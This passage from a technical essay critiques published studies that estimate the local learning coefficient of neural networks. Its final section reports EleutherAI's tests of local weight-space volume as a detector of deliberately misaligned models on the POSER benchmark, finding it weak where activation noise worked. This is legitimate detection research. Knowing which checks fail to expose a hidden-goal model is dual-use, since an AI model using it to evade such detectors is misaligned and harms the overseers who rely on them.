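The result also includes the difference in fit, which could hide a change in complexity. With a million examples at β = 1, a loss difference of 0.001 contributes 1,000 nats. Subtracting the difference in nβ·E_β[L_n], measured at both ends, leaves the difference in the information term, again without needing a reference loss. This difference still depends on γ, because γ defines the neighbourhoods being compared.

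For a model with and without a component, such as an attention head, the natural path multiplies the component's output by a factor α and moves α from 0 to 1:

F(with) − F(without) = nβ ∫₀¹ E_α[∂L_n/∂α] dα.

At α = 0 the component's weights no longer affect the loss, so they spread out over the tether and add nothing to F. When α is slightly above 0, these widely scattered weights can produce huge outputs, and the integrand may then spike, as it does at the hot end of a temperature path.

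These two paths form a cycle like the chemists'. To find how a head's contribution changed between checkpoints, we can either remove the head at each checkpoint, or move between the checkpoints once with the head and once without it. The two answers should agree. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model.

The refined LLC that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues use for attention heads is computed by sampling only the head's own weights and holding all others fixed. Suppose the loss is (u + v)², where u and v are weights in different heads. The LLC is ½ for the pair and also ½ for each head alone, so the heads' values add up to twice the pair's. If the loss is instead u²v², the pair has an LLC of ½ at the origin, but each head alone has an LLC of 0, because the loss stays at zero while the other weight is fixed at zero. Refined LLCs are therefore not shares of a network's total complexity,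 and a change in one head's refined LLC may come from a change in another head.

### What published comparisons rest on

The threshold curvature γ/(nβ), below which the tether dominates, differed widely between four studies:

| Study | γ | nβ | γ/(nβ) | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices, ResNet18 | 1 | about 4,600 | 0.0002 | 2,500–3,000 |
| Compression, language models | 300 | 30 | 10 | 100–200 |
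| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 6,000 |
| Modular addition | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 700 |

The actual ResNet18 threshold is about 0.36, because its short chains act like a tether of strength 1,700. Thresholds are hard to compare across architectures because curvature depends on the scale of the weights.

**Training choices.** Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9, using five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. The learning-rate and batch-size results looked similar when they repeated those experiments with momentum. They chose the sampler settings once for each set of experiments and manually removed negative or divergent estimates, which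 they say were rare.

A change in the scale of the weights could produce this whole pattern. ResNet18 normally uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant doesn't change the network's predictions. Gradient steps can only make such weights longer, and the weights grow faster with a higher learning rate, noisier gradients or more momentum. Doubling these weights divides the curvature of the loss with respect to them by four. In the bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1, dividing every curvature by four lowers the estimate from 304 to 266, while λ stays at 500. Measuring the length of the weights, or rescaling them to a common length before sampling, would test this explanation.

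Lau and colleagues also found lower estimates with stronger L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The reference loss is a more likely problem here. Regularised training stops where the penalty balances the slope of the loss, but the sampler used the loss without the penalty, so the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss it used. A stronger penalty can leave a steeper slope at those weights, which lowers the estimate.

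They also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise the tethered free energy, on a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights. Across 80 training runs with each optimiser, entropy-SGD had lower estimates of λ, though both were around 1,000. The estimator detects a difference that the optimiser was built to produce. But entropy-SGD favours wide basins at a finite scale, so the result doesn't show that λ itself differs.

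**Stages in transformer training.** *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses the LLC curve to divide the training of small transformers into stages, and relates these stages to the appearance of new abilities. Lau and colleagues tested how repeatable LLC estimates are on a two-layer language model with 3.4 million weights. They used γ = 100 and 20 chains of 200 draws, and the final estimates were very similar across ten training runs.

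A reference error that fades as training converges could produce a general rise in the curve, but it is less likely to produce several separate stages that coincide with changes in behaviour. Changes in the steepness of the loss could produce such stages if learning a new ability makes the loss more sensitive to weights that were already constrained. The evidence therefore supports the timing of the stages better than the claim that each rise measures an increase in λ.

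Attention heads in one model usually have the same number of weights, which removes one source of difference between their estimates. But a head with a stronger effect on the output can have a higher estimate simply because the loss is steeper along its directions.

**Compression of language models.** *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares LLC estimates with how far Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, can be compressed. In the main test, the researchers rounded every weight to one of n_q evenly spaced values and found the smallest n_q that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats per token. Later checkpoints had higher LLC estimates and needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, linear fits had R² of at least 0.98.

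The evidence is weaker than those fits suggest. Both quantities rise during training, and plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves. The fits leave out some checkpoints. The theory also predicts that the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, grows linearly with λ, but the fitted lines use n_q itself. At a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term of the prediction is λ/d bits per weight. For a λ estimate of 300 on the largest model, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits, so the terms that the theory leaves out must account for nearly all of the bits per weight.

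The two measurements also cover different scales of loss. The estimates are in the hundreds. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks lose 3.3 nats per token on average, more than six times the loss allowed in the compression test.

Reference errors matter little here, because at nβ = 30 an error of 0.01 nats moves the estimate by only 0.3. Steepness is a more plausible explanation for the correlation. In a quadratic bowl, rounding with spacing Δ raises the loss by about Tr(H)Δ²/24, where Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. If the loss becomes four times as steep, n_q has to double to keep that increase the same. The LLC estimate quadruples when the tether dominates, but λ doesn't change. So the correlation is good evidence that the estimates track sensitivity to changes in the weights, but little evidence about λ.

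Other compression methods gave mixed support. The fits were worse when the rounding range was set to cover the largest weight rather than to minimise the loss. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Sensitivity to noise proportional to each weight also mostly rose with the LLC. The relationship was more complicated for noise of a fixed size, which the researchers attribute to changes in the size of the weights. A tether of fixed strength is also sensitive to those changes.

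Comparisons between model sizes are even less reliable. The step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and the chains were half as long for models with at least a billion parameters.

**Reinforcement learning.** *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trains a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner. At first, the mouse moves up or left at random. It then learns to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Across 25 trained models, the average LLC estimates in these three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

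The estimates for all three phases used the same reward settings and sampler, and the grid is small enough to compute regret exactly. The early policies are still a concern because later training improves on them. If the sampler also reaches better policies, the early estimates fall, which exaggerates the pattern. But to explain the whole gap between the first two phases, the error in average regret would have to be about 0.1, which is large when the best possible return is below 1. Plots of the sampled regret should show an error of that size.

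Estimates are also limited because a policy's regret can rise by no more than its own return. At nβ = 1,000, an estimate can't exceed 1,000 times that return. This limit can't explain the estimate of 28 in the first phase, because a policy that reliably reaches the corner has a return far above 0.028. The jumps are therefore hard to attribute to a reference error or this limit, although greater steepness could still explain part of them.

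The estimates also fall slowly during the last phase, while the policy hardly changes. The study interprets this as a move to simpler representations. Another possibility is that the network becomes more confident in its choices, so that weight changes of a fixed size affect its actions less.

**Grokking.** Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the average LLC estimate over 100 seeds peaked after the network memorised the training data, then fell as the network began to generalise. The curves were similar for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. All these runs used the same sampler settings, so they test whether the result holds when training changes, but not whether it depends on how the estimator is set up.

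Cullen and colleagues also tracked Tr(H), which peaked and fell with the LLC around the transition. A general flattening of the loss could explain that part of the curve. But afterwards the LLC estimate kept falling while Tr(H) rose. In the quadratic formula, this can happen only if some directions become flatter while others become steeper, as they would if the network relied on fewer directions. This comparison is the hardest one here to explain as an effect of the tether.

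Their test of absolute scaling is less informative, because many measures that grow with network size would pass it. They derive λ = ½K(3p − 1) for K hidden neurons and find that the final estimates grow linearly with both p and K. These networks have 3pK weights, so the formula equals half the number of weights minus ½ per neuron.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives about 80,900. The training loss contains only about 59,500 squared errors, so a quadratic minimum with zero training loss has at most that many constrained directions, and λ can't exceed about 29,800. The estimates use the training loss, so they can't confirm the formula's absolute value.

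### Local volume as a detector

These measurements might expose a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons. EleutherAI, the research group behind the preconditioned ray method, tested whether local volume could do this. The idea was that a model engaged in hidden strategic reasoning might be easier to disrupt by changing its weights, and so have a smaller volume.

The test used POSER, a benchmark that includes language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Earlier work on POSER had found that adding random noise to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text, separated aligned from misaligned models well. EleutherAI reproduced this result with large amounts of noise. But when it changed the weights at random instead, the misaligned models' behaviour changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did, the opposite of what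 the researchers expected. The volume estimate was a mediocre detector of misalignment, whether a larger or a smaller volume was taken as the sign of it. Restricting the changes to the layer used in the activation test didn't help, and neither did using the same measure of behavioural change for both methods.

EleutherAI also tried to detect unusual inputs by estimating a separate volume for each one. It scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.380, so anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes. A second method compared the lengths of fixed rays with those for trusted data and scored 0.572. The ten other detectors, most of them based on activations or related signals, scored between 0.581 and 0.762. Reversing the first volume detector would raise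 its score to 0.620, which is still below nine of those ten. A user would also have to know in advance to reverse it.

These failures don't rule out a difference in true volume. The model test used only 25 random directions, and typical rays mostly reflect the steepest directions. But any practical detector would have the same limitation, and activation noise worked on the same benchmark. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this line of work. It argues that individual weights have no clear meaning, and now measures how a model's behaviour depends on its training data instead.
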